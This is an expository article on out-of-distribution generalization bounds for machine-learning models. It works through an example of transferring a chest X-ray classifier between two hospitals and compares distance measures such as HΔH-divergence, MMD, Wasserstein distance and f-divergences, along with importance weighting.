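# Out-of-distribution generalization bounds: how they are built, what they assume and where they fail

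## The terms of an out-of-distribution bound

An out-of-distribution generalization bound is an inequality that puts an upper limit on how often a machine-learning model will err on data that differ systematically from its training data. Classical learning theory covers the easier case where training examples and future data come from the same distribution, so a model that makes few errors on a large training sample will probably make few errors later. That assumption often fails in practice. For example, someone might train a spam filter on an office mailbox and then use it at home, or marine biologists might train a fish-recognition program on video from the Mediterranean and then use it in the Indian Ocean.

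Both examples come from *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020). Domain adaptation is the usual name for the problem, and according to the survey, its first rigorous analysis was in a 2007 paper by Shai Ben-David and co-authors. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) later extended that analysis. Some two dozen more bounds have appeared since, and they use quite different mathematics but have similar components.

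### Two hospitals

Hospital A has 6,000 chest X-rays, each labeled by a radiologist as pneumonia or no pneumonia. A team trains a classifier on them, and hospital B would like to use it. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) opens with this kind of transfer between hospitals, because machine learning often fails at it and doctors would want a guarantee before relying on the classifier.

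The source, S, is the distribution that supplied the training data, and the target, T, is the distribution on which the model will be used. S is the process of patients, scanners and radiologists that produced the 6,000 X-rays at hospital A, not the data set itself, and it would produce different X-rays next month. A model h is a function that takes an X-ray x and returns a verdict h(x). The model class H contains every model that the training procedure could have returned, for instance a fixed neural network architecture with every possible setting of its weights. A loss function ℓ scores the verdict against the label y. The zero-one loss, which counts mistakes, is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one.

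The risk of a model is its expected loss on a distribution:

R_S(h) = E_S[ℓ(h(x), y)]  and  R_T(h) = E_T[ℓ(h(x), y)]

With the zero-one loss, risk is simply the error rate over everything the distribution could produce. The empirical risk is the average loss on a sample of n examples, and a hat marks it:

R̂_S(h) = (1/n) · [ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(h(xₙ), yₙ)]

On the training sample this is the training error. The team can compute R̂_S(h). Hospital B cares about R_T(h).

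### What can change, and what the team can see

A distribution over pairs of inputs and labels combines how often each input occurs with how likely each label is given that input. Under covariate shift, only the input frequencies change. Hospital B might have older patients and a different scanner from hospital A, but the probability that a given image is labeled "pneumonia" would be the same at both. Proofs that rely on covariate shift often also assume overlap, meaning that every input possible in the target is also possible in the source. Overlap fails if B's scanner produces images that A's scanner never could.

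Under label shift, the proportions of the labels change, while the images within each label keep their distribution. This normally changes the probability of a label given the image as well, and covariate shift is then the wrong assumption. Suppose a certain shadow appears on 80% of X-rays with pneumonia and on 10% of those without. If 5% of the patients at A have pneumonia, a patient there with the shadow has pneumonia with probability 0.04/(0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%. If 20% of the patients at B have pneumonia, the probability there is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.08), or about 67%.

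The relation between input and label can also change on its own. For example, radiologists at B might count faint shadows as pneumonia while those at A do not. Researchers call this concept shift or posterior drift. A real move between hospitals probably involves all of these shifts to some degree.

Authors differ in how much shift between domains they allow. Breitholtz and Johansson assume covariate shift and overlap throughout. Ben-David and colleagues let the labeling differ between the two domains, but their bound is useful only if some single model has low error in both. The summed error of the best such model is called the joint error, λ.

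The data B sends determines what the team can check. If B sends X-rays with verdicts, the team can count errors on them or train on data from both hospitals. Ben-David and colleagues study learners that minimize α times the empirical target error plus (1 − α) times the empirical source error, so the learner uses only A's data when α = 0 and only B's when α = 1. More often, B sends images without verdicts. The team can then compare the two hospitals' images, but it cannot count errors at B or tell from the images alone whether B's radiologists read them differently. Breitholtz and Johansson therefore treat covariate shift as an assumption that no statistical test can verify.

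Sometimes there are no data from the target, B. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, the slides of a short course on transfer learning, give self-driving cars as an example of a target from which data are hard to collect. Any claim about the target then depends on assumptions from outside the data.

### An identity that always holds

For any model h, whatever the two distributions are,

R_T(h) = R̂_S(h) + [R_S(h) − R̂_S(h)] + [R_T(h) − R_S(h)]

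This decomposition requires no assumptions, because R̂_S(h) and R_S(h) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so cancel. Suppose the classifier errs on 4% of the training X-rays, but would err on 6% of all the X-rays that hospital A could produce and 13% of those at hospital B. Then 13 = 4 + 2 + 7. The 2 points are R_S(h) − R̂_S(h), the gap that comes from judging the model on a finite sample. The 7 points are the transfer gap, R_T(h) − R_S(h). Either difference can be negative. For example, the model may do better at hospital B than at hospital A if B's patients are easier to classify.

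*HyCOP* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on learned solvers for differential equations, uses the same decomposition. It separates the gap due to distribution shift from the one due to finite samples and the one due to optimization, meaning the loss that imperfect training adds.

The transfer gap splits once more, again exactly, with the help of an imaginary data set: the X-rays of hospital A as the radiologists of hospital B would read them. Write R_mix(h) for the model's risk on it. Then

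R_T(h) − R_S(h) = [R_T(h) − R_mix(h)] + [R_mix(h) − R_S(h)]

R_T(h) and R_mix(h) both use B's readings, so R_T(h) − R_mix(h) measures the effect of changing the images. R_mix(h) − R_S(h) measures the effect of changing the readings, because both risks use A's images. If the classifier errs on 9% of the imaginary set, the change in images accounts for 4 points of the 7-point transfer gap and the change in readings for the other 3.

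Feng and Tian use this hybrid to prove the oldest bound in the family, in the simplified setting where an image determines its label. They bound the effect of the images by the largest difference between the probabilities that the two input distributions assign to the same event, and the effect of the readings by how often the two labelling rules disagree on source inputs. The other hybrid, B's X-rays as A's radiologists would read them, works equally well, and Ben-David and colleagues use whichever hybrid gives the smaller disagreement.

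Nobody can compute the brackets exactly, because each contains a risk that nobody observes. To get a bound, one replaces each bracket by something at least as large that one can compute or is prepared to assume:

- The sampling term replaces R_S(h) − R̂_S(h). It depends on the number of examples and on how rich the model class is.
- The mismatch term replaces the part of the transfer gap that comes from the inputs. It grows with some distance between the source and target distributions, and unlabelled inputs from both are often enough to estimate that distance.
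- The label term replaces the part that comes from the labels. Without target labels it is an assumption with a number attached.

### The bound for a trained model

So far h has been any model. The team, though, uses the particular model ĥ that training returned, and it may want to know how ĥ compares with the best model it could have had. The argument needs two limits that hold for every h in H at the same time:

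|R_S(h) − R̂_S(h)| ≤ ε  and  |R_T(h) − R_S(h)| ≤ Δ

Let h_T be the model in H with the lowest target risk. Nobody knows which model that is, but the proof only needs it to exist. Let η be the optimization error, the amount by which the training error of ĥ exceeds the lowest training error in the class. If training finds the true minimum, η is zero. Five steps lead from ĥ to h_T:

1. R_T(ĥ) ≤ R_S(ĥ) + Δ, which moves the question from hospital B to hospital A.
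2. R_S(ĥ) ≤ R̂_S(ĥ) + ε, which moves it from everything A could produce to the 6,000 X-rays.
3. R̂_S(ĥ) ≤ R̂_S(h_T) + η, because no model in the class beats ĥ on the training sample by more than η, and h_T is in the class.
4. R̂_S(h_T) ≤ R_S(h_T) + ε, back from the sample to hospital A.
5. R_S(h_T) ≤ R_T(h_T) + Δ, back from A to B.

Substituting each line into the one before gives

R_T(ĥ) ≤ R_T(h_T) + 2ε + 2Δ + η

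Here R_T(h_T) is the approximation term, the error that remains even for the best model in the class. The sampling term is 2ε and the transfer term is 2Δ. The factors of two arise because the argument goes from target error to training error for ĥ and then back to target error for h_T, adding ε and Δ each time. Only step 3 uses the fact that ĥ was trained.

Stopping after step 2 gives a different, equally valid bound, R_T(ĥ) ≤ R̂_S(ĥ) + ε + Δ. It starts from the training error, which the team knows, so this is the form to use for certifying a model. The longer bound starts from the lowest target error the class allows, which nobody knows, and is useful for comparing the trained classifier with that best result. With a training error of 4%, a best possible error of 8% at hospital B, ε = 3%, Δ = 15% and η = 0, the certifying form bounds the classifier's error at hospital B by 4 + 3 + 15 = 22%,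 and the comparing form bounds the same error by 8 + 6 + 30 = 44%.

Feng and Tian reach the comparing form with the same factors of two, and call its parts the oracle, the error from learning from samples, posterior drift and covariate shift. They also derive a second bound that uses h_T itself as the intermediate step instead of the labelling rules. The distance between the distributions then enters only once and in a smaller version, but the source risk of h_T enters twice. When the two hospitals are identical, this bound therefore starts from three times the best achievable risk, 24% instead of 8%, even though there is no shift. *Lecture 2* lists the two results side by side without ranking them, which seems right because either can be smaller. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) also compares with the best target classifier, and there the difference grows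 with the joint error and with a distance between the domains.

### The probability 1 − δ, and how many models it covers

The limit ε cannot hold with certainty, because all 6,000 X-rays might by bad luck have come from unusually easy patients, making the training error misleadingly low. Theorems therefore guarantee the inequality only "with probability at least 1 − δ" over the draw of the sample. With δ = 0.05, if the team could collect 6,000 new X-rays many times, the inequality would fail in at most about 5% of the collections. The team cannot tell from the one collection it has whether the inequality fails there.

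A statement for a single model and a uniform statement, one that covers every model in the class at once, differ in size as well as in scope. For one model that somebody fixed before looking at the data, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expectation, gives

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

which is 1.8 percentage points for n = 6,000 and δ = 0.05. Now suppose the class contains 1,000 models and the team wants a limit that holds for all of them together. Dividing δ equally among them replaces ln(2/δ) by ln(2,000/δ), and ε rises to 3.0 points. A network with continuous weights has infinitely many settings, so a measure of the class's complexity has to take the place of the count.

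The uniform version is necessary for the trained model because training selects the model in the class with the lowest error on this particular sample, which favours models whose training error is low by luck. In the invented case, the classifier errs on 4% of the training sample and 6% of the source, a gap of 2 points. This exceeds the 1.8-point bound for a model fixed in advance, but doesn't contradict it, because the classifier was chosen using the sample. Step 4 of the derivation can use the smaller number because h_T does not depend on the sample.

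A bound on the transfer gap does not need to account for how the model was selected. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for a fixed model whose loss changes smoothly with the input, the gap is at most a constant times a distance between the two input distributions. The theorem does not involve a sample, so it also applies to the trained model, with that model's constant. Only the comparison with h_T requires a constant that also covers h_T.

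Estimating the distance from data makes the bound probabilistic again. The best-known theorem of Ben-David and colleagues holds for every h in the class with probability at least 1 − δ over the unlabelled samples used to estimate the distance, but its right-hand side still contains the true source risk. Replacing that risk with the training error requires a further sampling bound with its own δ, and the two failure probabilities add up. If each bound fails with probability at most 5%, both hold with probability at least 90%.

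### Adding up one case

Suppose the team arrives at a training error of 4%, a sampling term of 3%, a mismatch term of 10% and a label term of 5%. The table lists these beside values from the same invented case that no real team could know.

| Part | Actual value | Value in the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 4% | 4% |
| Finite sample | 2% | 3% |
| Different images | 4% | 10% |
| Different readings | 3% | 5% |
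| Error at hospital B | 13% | at most 22% |

The 22% means that, with the stated probability, the classifier's average error at hospital B is at most 22%, provided that 10% and 5% are valid upper limits on the two parts of the transfer gap. If the team guessed the 5% label term, and B's radiologists actually disagree with A's on 15% of images, the correct total is 32%, and the team could not have detected the mistake from the calculation.

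The 22% is an upper limit on the error at hospital B, not a forecast of it. The actual error here is 13%, and the bound would be just as valid if the error were 2%. The limit also applies only to the average over all patients at B. If the classifier got every X-ray wrong for one patient in ten, such as those too ill to stand for a proper image, it could still meet the limit by erring on no more than about 13% of the others. Because the zero-one loss counts a missed pneumonia and a false alarm equally, the errors could all be of one kind. Finally, T is hospital B as it was when the team estimated or assumed the terms, so a new scanner next year would change the target.

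A bound is vacuous when it is no smaller than the largest possible loss, which is 100% for the zero-one loss. Had the mismatch term been 90%, the bound would have been 102%, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. A vacuous bound is not evidence against the model, whose error at B may still be 13%. Even a non-vacuous bound can be weak. If one X-ray in five at B shows pneumonia, a program that always answers "no pneumonia" errs on 20% of them, which is better than the 22% that the team can certify for its classifier.

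### Sums and products

Most published bounds have this form. Breitholtz and Johansson say that a typical derivation first bounds the target risk by the source risk and some measure of the shift, then adds terms for the difference between the source risk and its empirical estimate. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes the classical bound in terms of the joint error, the dissimilarity of the domains, and a factor for classifier complexity and sample size.

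The parts do not always add. Of the 25 published bounds that Breitholtz and Johansson list, they mark 22 as additive and three as multiplicative, meaning that the sampling term and the measure of shift multiply each other. The simplest product comes from the density ratio w(x), which is how much more likely an input is in the target than in the source. Under covariate shift and overlap, the target risk equals the source average of w(x) times the loss. If w(x) never exceeds β∞, then

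R_T(h) ≤ β∞ · R_S(h) ≤ β∞ · (R̂_S(h) + ε)

Suppose the two hospitals differ only by covariate shift, so the label term is zero, and no image is more than three times as likely at B as at A. With a training error of 4% and a sampling term of 3%, the product bound is 3 × (4% + 3%) = 21%. The additive bound, with a mismatch term of 10%, is 4% + 3% + 10% = 17%. If a smaller training sample raises the sampling term to 6%, the additive bound rises by 3 points to 20% and the product bound by 9 points to 30%. The product bound is smaller for a nearly perfect classifier trained on a very large sample, because it approaches zero as the training error and sampling term do, while the additive bound never drops below 10%.

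Surveys don't all mean the same thing by "multiplicative". Redko and colleagues and Breitholtz and Johansson both sort published bounds into additive and multiplicative ones, but the former classify them by how the source error combines with the distance, and the latter by how the sampling term combines with it. A 2010 paper by Corinna Cortes and co-authors is therefore listed as additive in one table and multiplicative in the other.

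## Choosing a distance between the training and target distributions

In the hospital example, the team used a mismatch term of 10%. To get such a number from data, the team has to choose how to measure the distance between the two distributions. For one pair of distributions below, this choice changes the mismatch term from 2% to 100%.

Most of these distances have the same construction. The transfer gap R_T(h) − R_S(h) is the difference between two averages of a single function, the loss of h. If the loss belongs to a known set F of functions, the gap cannot exceed the largest difference in average that any function in F shows:

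γ_F(S, T) = sup { |E_T[f] − E_S[f]| : f in F }

Here sup, the supremum, is the largest value, or the limit the values approach if no function attains a largest value. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009) study this family, usually called integral probability metrics, in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*.

The argument fails if F does not contain the loss, and any other functions in F can only make the distance larger. If F contained only the loss, the distance would equal the gap exactly, but computing it would require labels from hospital B.

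### All bounded functions

To compare the choices, suppose each X-ray is reduced to one number, its brightness. The scanner at A produces only the even readings 0, 2, …, 98, and the scanner at B produces only the odd readings 1, 3, …, 99, with each scanner producing its readings equally often. B's readings are one unit higher than A's, a difference no radiologist would notice, yet the two scanners have no reading in common.

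If F contains every function with values between 0 and 1, the distance is the total variation, which is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any one event. Feng and Tian's bound already used this distance. The event "the reading is odd" has probability 0 at A and 1 at B, so the total variation is 100% and the bound is vacuous. F includes functions that jump up and down between neighbouring readings, which no sensible classifier's loss would do. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009) object more generally in *Domain Adaptation* that this distance can be large even where adaptation is easy.

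Conventions differ by a factor of two. Redko and colleagues define the L¹ distance as twice the number above, so it runs from 0 to 2, and the earliest bound of Ben-David and co-authors uses this doubled version. If the loss is between 0 and 1, the bound still holds with half that distance.

### Disagreements between two models

A smaller set comes from the model class itself. Suppose H contains the classifiers that answer "pneumonia" whenever the brightness is above some threshold. Two such classifiers disagree exactly on the readings between their thresholds. The HΔH-divergence of Ben-David and colleagues compares how often two models disagree at A and at B, and takes the worst pair:

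d_HΔH(S, T) = 2 · sup { |P_S(h ≠ h′) − P_T(h ≠ h′)| : h, h′ in H }

In any stretch of consecutive readings, the numbers of even and odd readings differ by at most one. Each reading has probability 1/50, so the probabilities that the two distributions give the stretch differ by at most 2%. This maximum difference is half the divergence, and it is the amount that enters the bound.

The loss of h is a disagreement between h and the labels, though, and the labels need not agree with any model in H. So F might not contain the loss, and the proof has to take a detour through h*, the model that attains the joint error λ = R_S(h*) + R_T(h*). If h errs on an image, then either h* errs on it too or the two models disagree. If they disagree, one of them errs. Hence

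1. R_T(h) ≤ R_T(h*) + P_T(h ≠ h*)
2. P_T(h ≠ h*) ≤ P_S(h ≠ h*) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T)
3. P_S(h ≠ h*) ≤ R_S(h) + R_S(h*)

and together R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ. The small distance therefore comes with an extra term that nobody can compute without target labels.

Mansour and colleagues extend the idea from counting mistakes to other losses. Their discrepancy is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in H, between the average of ℓ(h(x), h′(x)) at A and at B. For the zero-one loss it is exactly half the HΔH-divergence. Their bound requires a symmetric loss that satisfies the triangle inequality, as the absolute error does and the squared error does not. With h_S and h_T for the best models at A and B, and R_S(h, h′) for the average loss between two models, the bound is

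R_T(h) ≤ R_T(h_T) + R_S(h, h_S) + disc(S, T) + R_S(h_S, h_T)

Suppose the same model is best at both hospitals, with errors of 5% at A and 8% at B. Suppose also that the trained classifier errs on 6% of A's images and disagrees with the best model on 3% of them. This bound is then 8 + 3 = 11% plus the discrepancy, while the bound with λ is 6 + (5 + 8) = 19% plus the same discrepancy. When the best models at the two hospitals differ, either bound can be smaller.

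The discrepancy can be zero for two different distributions. With linear models and squared loss, for instance, it depends only on the averages of products of pairs of input coordinates, so it is zero whenever two distributions share those averages. This is an advantage because the discrepancy leaves out differences between the hospitals that cannot affect how much two models' predictions differ on average.

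The set can be made smaller still, because Step 2 uses only pairs that include h, and h is known once training is over. Wang and Mao (2024), in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, therefore fix h and vary only h′. One could also compare only models near a good one, but *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) notes that standard domain adaptation offers no way to estimate such local discrepancies, so algorithms cannot use them.

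For neural networks the gain over total variation may be small, because a network flexible enough to tell odd readings from even ones would bring the 2% back up to 100%. Redko and colleagues illustrate the same effect with two intermingled samples. A linear classifier can hardly separate them but a nonlinear one separates them fairly well, so the divergence is much larger for the nonlinear class on the same data.

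### Smooth functions

Instead of restricting F to what the models can do, one can restrict it to functions that change gradually.

The maximum mean discrepancy does this with a kernel k(x, x′), a measure of similarity between two inputs such as exp(−(x − x′)²/2σ²). Weighted sums of similarities to chosen points form a space of functions with a norm, which is large for functions that are tall or change quickly. F is the unit ball of this space, the functions with norm at most 1. In this case the supremum has a formula:

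MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(t, t′)] − 2 E[k(x, t)]

where x and x′ are independent draws from the source and t and t′ from the target. For the two scanners and σ = 10, the distance is about 0.014. If covariate shift holds and the expected loss, as a function of the input, has norm B, the transfer gap is at most B times this distance, or about 4 percentage points for B = 3. If the expected loss only stays within ε of such a function, the bound grows by 2ε. For a neural network, B and ε are usually guesses.

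The Wasserstein distance W1 starts from a different picture, the work of moving one distribution onto the other. Let z stand for a data point. A transport plan π is a joint distribution of pairs (z, z′) in which z by itself has distribution S and z′ by itself has distribution T. W1 is the smallest average distance that any plan achieves:

W1(S, T) = inf { E_π[dist(z, z′)] : π a transport plan from S to T }

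Here inf denotes the infimum, or greatest lower bound. For the scanners, the plan that moves every reading up by one has an average distance of 1. No plan has a smaller average distance, because the mean reading is 49 at A and 50 at B.

The Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem brings this distance into the same family as the others. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output changes by at most L per unit of distance, and according to the theorem,

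W1(S, T) = sup { E_T[f] − E_S[f] : f is 1-Lipschitz }

One half of the theorem has a short proof. For any plan π and any 1-Lipschitz f, the difference E_T[f] − E_S[f] equals E_π[f(z′) − f(z)], which is at most E_π[dist(z, z′)]. The harder half is proving that the largest such difference over all 1-Lipschitz f equals the smallest expected distance over all plans π.

The generalization bound needs only the short half. Let z = (x, y) be an image with its label, and suppose that the loss of h is L-Lipschitz in the two together. Then for every plan,

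R_T(h) − R_S(h) = E_π[ℓ(h(x′), y′) − ℓ(h(x), y)] ≤ L · E_π[dist(z, z′)]

and the best plan gives R_T(h) − R_S(h) ≤ L · W1(S, T). Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, derive a version that adds a second Wasserstein term for how much the trained model depends on each training example. The distance between two data points is also up to the team, and both L and W1 change with it. Whether a network's L is finite and known is a separate question.

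### When only the inputs can be compared

The inequality with labeled data points does not assume covariate shift, because W1 penalizes transport plans that move images between different labels. But the team would need labels from B to estimate W1 between labeled data points. With images alone, it can only compare the input distributions, S_X and T_X, which requires two further assumptions.

One is covariate shift. The other is that the expected loss at an input, g(x) = E[ℓ(h(x), y) | x], varies smoothly with x. If g is L′-Lipschitz, then

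R_T(h) − R_S(h) = E_T[g(x)] − E_S[g(x)] ≤ L′ · W1(S_X, T_X)

A smooth model does not guarantee that g is smooth. Suppose that, at both hospitals, every image with an odd brightness reading shows pneumonia and no image with an even reading does. Covariate shift holds because the labelling rule is the same. Suppose also that all readings at A are even and all readings at B are odd, with the two input distributions only one unit apart. A classifier that always answers "no pneumonia" is constant, and therefore smooth, but it makes no errors at A and errs on every image at B. Its expected loss jumps from 0 to 1 between neighbouring readings because the labels change.

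For a model that returns a probability h(x) and a loss equal to its absolute error, the requirement can be worked out. Let p(x) be the probability of pneumonia given the image. Then g = p + h − 2ph, and for any two images

g(x) − g(x′) = [p(x) − p(x′)] · [1 − 2h(x)] + [h(x) − h(x′)] · [1 − 2p(x′)]

Both factors containing a 2 lie between −1 and 1, so L′ is at most the Lipschitz constant of h plus that of p. The team trained h and can examine it, but any value given for p's constant is a claim about medicine and radiologists.

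If the models are thresholds, the same odd-even rule makes the joint error 98%. The HΔH-divergence is still small, but with such a large joint error the bound correctly gives no useful guarantee about the target error.

### Which ones a team can compute

| Distance | Functions in the set | Two scanners | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | All with values from 0 to 1 | 100% | No reliable estimate from samples in general |
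| Half the HΔH-divergence | Disagreements between two models | 2% for thresholds | Needs the best classifier of source against target |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Unit ball of a kernel | 0.014 for σ = 10 | Formula |
| W1 | 1-Lipschitz functions | 1 unit of brightness | Linear program |

The last two rows follow Sriperumbudur and colleagues, who estimate the maximum mean discrepancy in closed form and W1 by linear programming. Neither estimate involves the network, which enters the bound only through B or L. Their empirical estimator of total variation does not converge reliably to the true value, because two samples of continuous data almost never share a point. The event "this image is in the first sample" therefore separates them perfectly, even when both come from the same hospital.

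Total variation is also the least informative distance when the supports do not overlap (the two distributions have no inputs in common), because it is then 100% no matter how close the inputs are. W1 and the maximum mean discrepancy with a smooth kernel fall smoothly to zero as the two scanners' readings approach each other.

Ben-David and colleagues turned the supremum in the HΔH-divergence into a classification problem. They label the images from A "source" and those from B "target", then look for the classifier that best separates the two sets, considering only classifiers that mark where two models in H disagree. Half the empirical divergence is 1 minus the sum of that classifier's error rates on A and B. If it errs on 30% of A's images and 20% of B's, half the divergence is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. For neural networks, nobody knows how to find the best classifier with certainty, and gradient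 descent returns a good one that may not be the best.

The guarantee is lost if training doesn't find the best source-target classifier, because any function in F gives a lower bound on the supremum and a generalization bound needs an upper one. Worse training of this classifier tends to lower the estimated mismatch, and with it the reported limit. Suppose the best classifier errs on 5% of each hospital's images, so the mismatch term should be 90%, but training stops at one that errs on 45% of each. The team then computes a mismatch of 1 − (0.45 + 0.45) = 10%. With the 4% training error, 3% sampling term and 5% label term of the earlier example, it reports a limit of 22% when the correct total is 102%.

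The same problem arises when someone estimates W1 by training a network as the function f. The definition of W1 by transport plans avoids it, because any plan gives an upper bound on W1. A suboptimal plan makes the generalization bound looser but leaves it valid. For the HΔH-divergence, one can replace F with a larger set over which the supremum is computable and accept a larger mismatch term. Both remedies address only the optimization, and the step from samples to distributions needs a separate correction.

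### Reweighting the training data

The identity behind the product bound also offers a way to do without a distance altogether. Under covariate shift and overlap, with w(x) = T(x)/S(x) and g(x) again for the expected loss at x,

R_T(h) = Σ T(x) · g(x) = Σ S(x) · w(x) · g(x) = E_S[w(x) · ℓ(h(x), y)]

with integrals in place of the sums for continuous inputs. The team can therefore estimate the target risk from its own labeled X-rays, a method called importance weighting.

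Suppose 80% of hospital A's patients are under 65 and 20% are older, while at hospital B the shares are 40% and 60%. The weights are 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for younger patients and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for older ones. If the classifier errs on 2% of younger and 12% of older patients at either hospital, its error at A is 4%. The weighted average is 0.8 · 0.5 · 2% + 0.2 · 3 · 12% = 8%, which equals its error at B.

Weighting can increase the variance of the estimate. For a loss between 0 and 1, the variance of a weighted average over n examples is at most E_S[w²]/n, so as a rule of thumb, n weighted examples are worth about n/E_S[w²] ordinary ones. For the two age groups, E_S[w²] = 0.8 · 0.25 + 0.2 · 9 = 2, so the 6,000 X-rays are worth about 3,000 ordinary ones.

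Weighting cannot correct for cases that are missing from the source. If 5% of B's patients are children and A treats none, the weighted average covers only the other 95% of B's patients. The classifier could be wrong about every child, so an upper limit on its error at B has to add the full 5 percentage points. The two scanners are the extreme case, because no reading at B occurs at A and so weighting gives no information about the error at B.

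The team also has to estimate w, for example by training a classifier to tell the hospitals apart. If the classifier is trained on equally many images from each hospital and its probabilities are accurate, w(x) is its odds that image x came from B. Using an estimate ŵ in place of w can shift the result by up to E_S|ŵ(x) − w(x)|, which is also unobserved.

### Forty small shifts

Importance weighting deteriorates quickly as the number of input coordinates grows. Suppose d independent coordinates describe each image, and that each has a normal distribution with variance 1, with mean 0 at A and mean 0.5 at B. Write δ for the vector of shifts, so that ‖δ‖² = 0.25d. The ratio of the two normal densities is

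w(x) = exp(δ·x − ‖δ‖²/2)

For a normal vector x with mean zero and unit variances, E[exp(2δ·x)] = exp(2‖δ‖²). Therefore

E_S[w²] = exp(2‖δ‖² − ‖δ‖²) = exp(‖δ‖²) = exp(0.25d)

| Coordinates d | E_S[w²] | What 6,000 X-rays are worth | Total variation | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 4,673 | 20% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 12.2 | 492 | 57% | 1.58 |
| 20 | 148 | 40 | 74% | 2.24 |
| 40 | 22,026 | 0.3 | 89% | 3.16 |

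The two distributions overlap at every d, because a normal distribution gives every region some probability, but at d = 40 the 6,000 X-rays have an effective sample size below one. The largest density ratio β∞ is infinite even at d = 1, so the previous section's product bound is useless here.

Someone guessing the hospital from any single coordinate would be right only about 60% of the time, but using all forty would raise that to 94%. The total variation is therefore large. For linear classifiers, including constant ones, half the HΔH-divergence is just as large, because a linear rule defines the event that best separates the hospitals.

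W1 is the length of δ, so it grows only as the square root of d. If the expected loss changes by at most 3 percentage points per unit of distance, the mismatch term at d = 40 is 9.5 points. This is the clearest case for preferring W1, although the benefit depends entirely on the 3-point limit.

The other solution is to know which coordinates affect the expected loss. If only one of the forty did, the team could weight by that coordinate alone, and E_S[w²] would be 1.28 again.

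Mansour and colleagues keep the source examples but weight them to minimize the discrepancy between the weighted sample and the target sample. Finding the weights is a linear program for the zero-one loss and a semidefinite program for squared loss, a convex problem that standard methods solve in polynomial time. The weights need not equal the density ratio, so they can avoid extreme values that would not help the models, but a mismatch term remains in the bound.

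### Information-theoretic distances

Another family, the f-divergences, measures how far the density ratio w is from 1. An f-divergence is the source average of φ(w), where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. Choosing φ(w) = w ln w gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and φ(w) = (w − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence. The chi-squared divergence has already appeared, since E_S[w²] = 1 + χ²(T‖S). Total variation is also an f-divergence, and according to Sriperumbudur and colleagues it is the only non-trivial one that is also an integral probability metric.

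For a loss between 0 and 1, the transfer gap is at most √(KL/2). Liu and colleagues point out that, for bounded losses, the total variation bound is never larger than this one or their other f-divergence bounds. In the example with forty shifts, the KL divergence is ‖δ‖²/2 = 5, so the KL bound is √2.5, or 158%, while the total variation bound is 89%.

That ranking holds when the range of the loss is all that one knows about it. The chi-squared divergence can also use the variance. Since R_T(h) − R_S(h) equals the source average of (w − 1) times the loss minus its mean, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

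|R_T(h) − R_S(h)| ≤ √( Var_S(loss) · χ²(T‖S) )

A classifier that errs on 6% of images at A has a loss with variance 0.06 · 0.94 = 0.056. With one shifted coordinate, χ² is 0.28. The χ² bound on the gap is then 12.7 points, and the total variation bound is 19.7 points.

KL divergences have another attraction, which is that they combine easily with the sampling term. Wu, Manton and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Transfer Learning*, bound the expected difference between target risk and training error. When all the training data come from the source and the loss has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, each training example contributes

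√( 2σ² · [I(W; Z) + KL(S‖T)] )

where I(W; Z), the mutual information, measures how much the trained weights W reveal about the training example Z, and the bound averages these contributions. It limits an average over all possible training samples, so it is not a statement with probability 1 − δ about the one sample the team has.

The order of the two distributions matters in this formula. KL(S‖T) is infinite when the source contains data that the target never produces, even if the source covers the target completely. Importance weighting instead fails when the target contains data that the source never produces. Wu and colleagues give versions of the formula with other f-divergences and with the Wasserstein distance for when the KL divergence is infinite.

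An f-divergence is also a supremum, of a slightly different kind:

D(T‖S) = sup { E_T[f] − E_S[φ*(f)] : all functions f }

where φ* is another convex function, derived from φ. It is tempting to get an estimable distance by letting f run only over the losses that models in H can have. But φ*(u) is never smaller than u, so each f contributes at most E_T[f] − E_S[f]. As Wang and Mao explain, the restricted supremum is therefore a lower bound on the very difference that the proof has to bound from above. A 2021 framework by David Acuna and co-authors got around this by adding an absolute value to the theory. Their algorithm left it out, so the algorithm's good results said little about the bound. Wang and Mao instead allow f to be any multiple of a loss and take a square root of the result. For the KL divergence and a loss between 0 and 1 they obtain

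R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + √(2 · D_h(T‖S)) + λ

where D_h is the restricted divergence for the model h and never exceeds the full one. It is still a supremum over models, so a team that estimates it by training a network faces the problem of the source-target classifier again.

Liu and colleagues join the two families. They describe the comparison as reshaping one pile of earth into another in two stages, with an f-divergence as the cost of one stage and an integral probability metric as the cost of the other. The intermediate shape η can be any distribution, and the bound uses the cheapest one. For a fixed model with loss between 0 and 1, and with total variation in the role of the f-divergence, the idea reduces to

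R_T(h) − R_S(h) ≤ inf over η of [ L · W1(S, η) + TV(η, T) ]

In the two-scanner example, under covariate shift, the expected loss changes by at most 5 points per unit of brightness. Suppose that 2% of B's images are now overexposed, with a reading of 100, and the rest have odd readings as before. The total variation is still 100%. W1 doubles to 2 units because some of the mass has to move as far as 100, so the bound on the gap is 10 points. The bound is smaller if the intermediate distribution η is B's scanner without the fault. Moving from A to η then contributes one unit of W1, or 5 points, and adding the overexposed images contributes 2 points of total variation, for a total of 7 points. A poorly chosen η would still give a valid bound, but a larger one.

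## Checking the Lipschitz assumption

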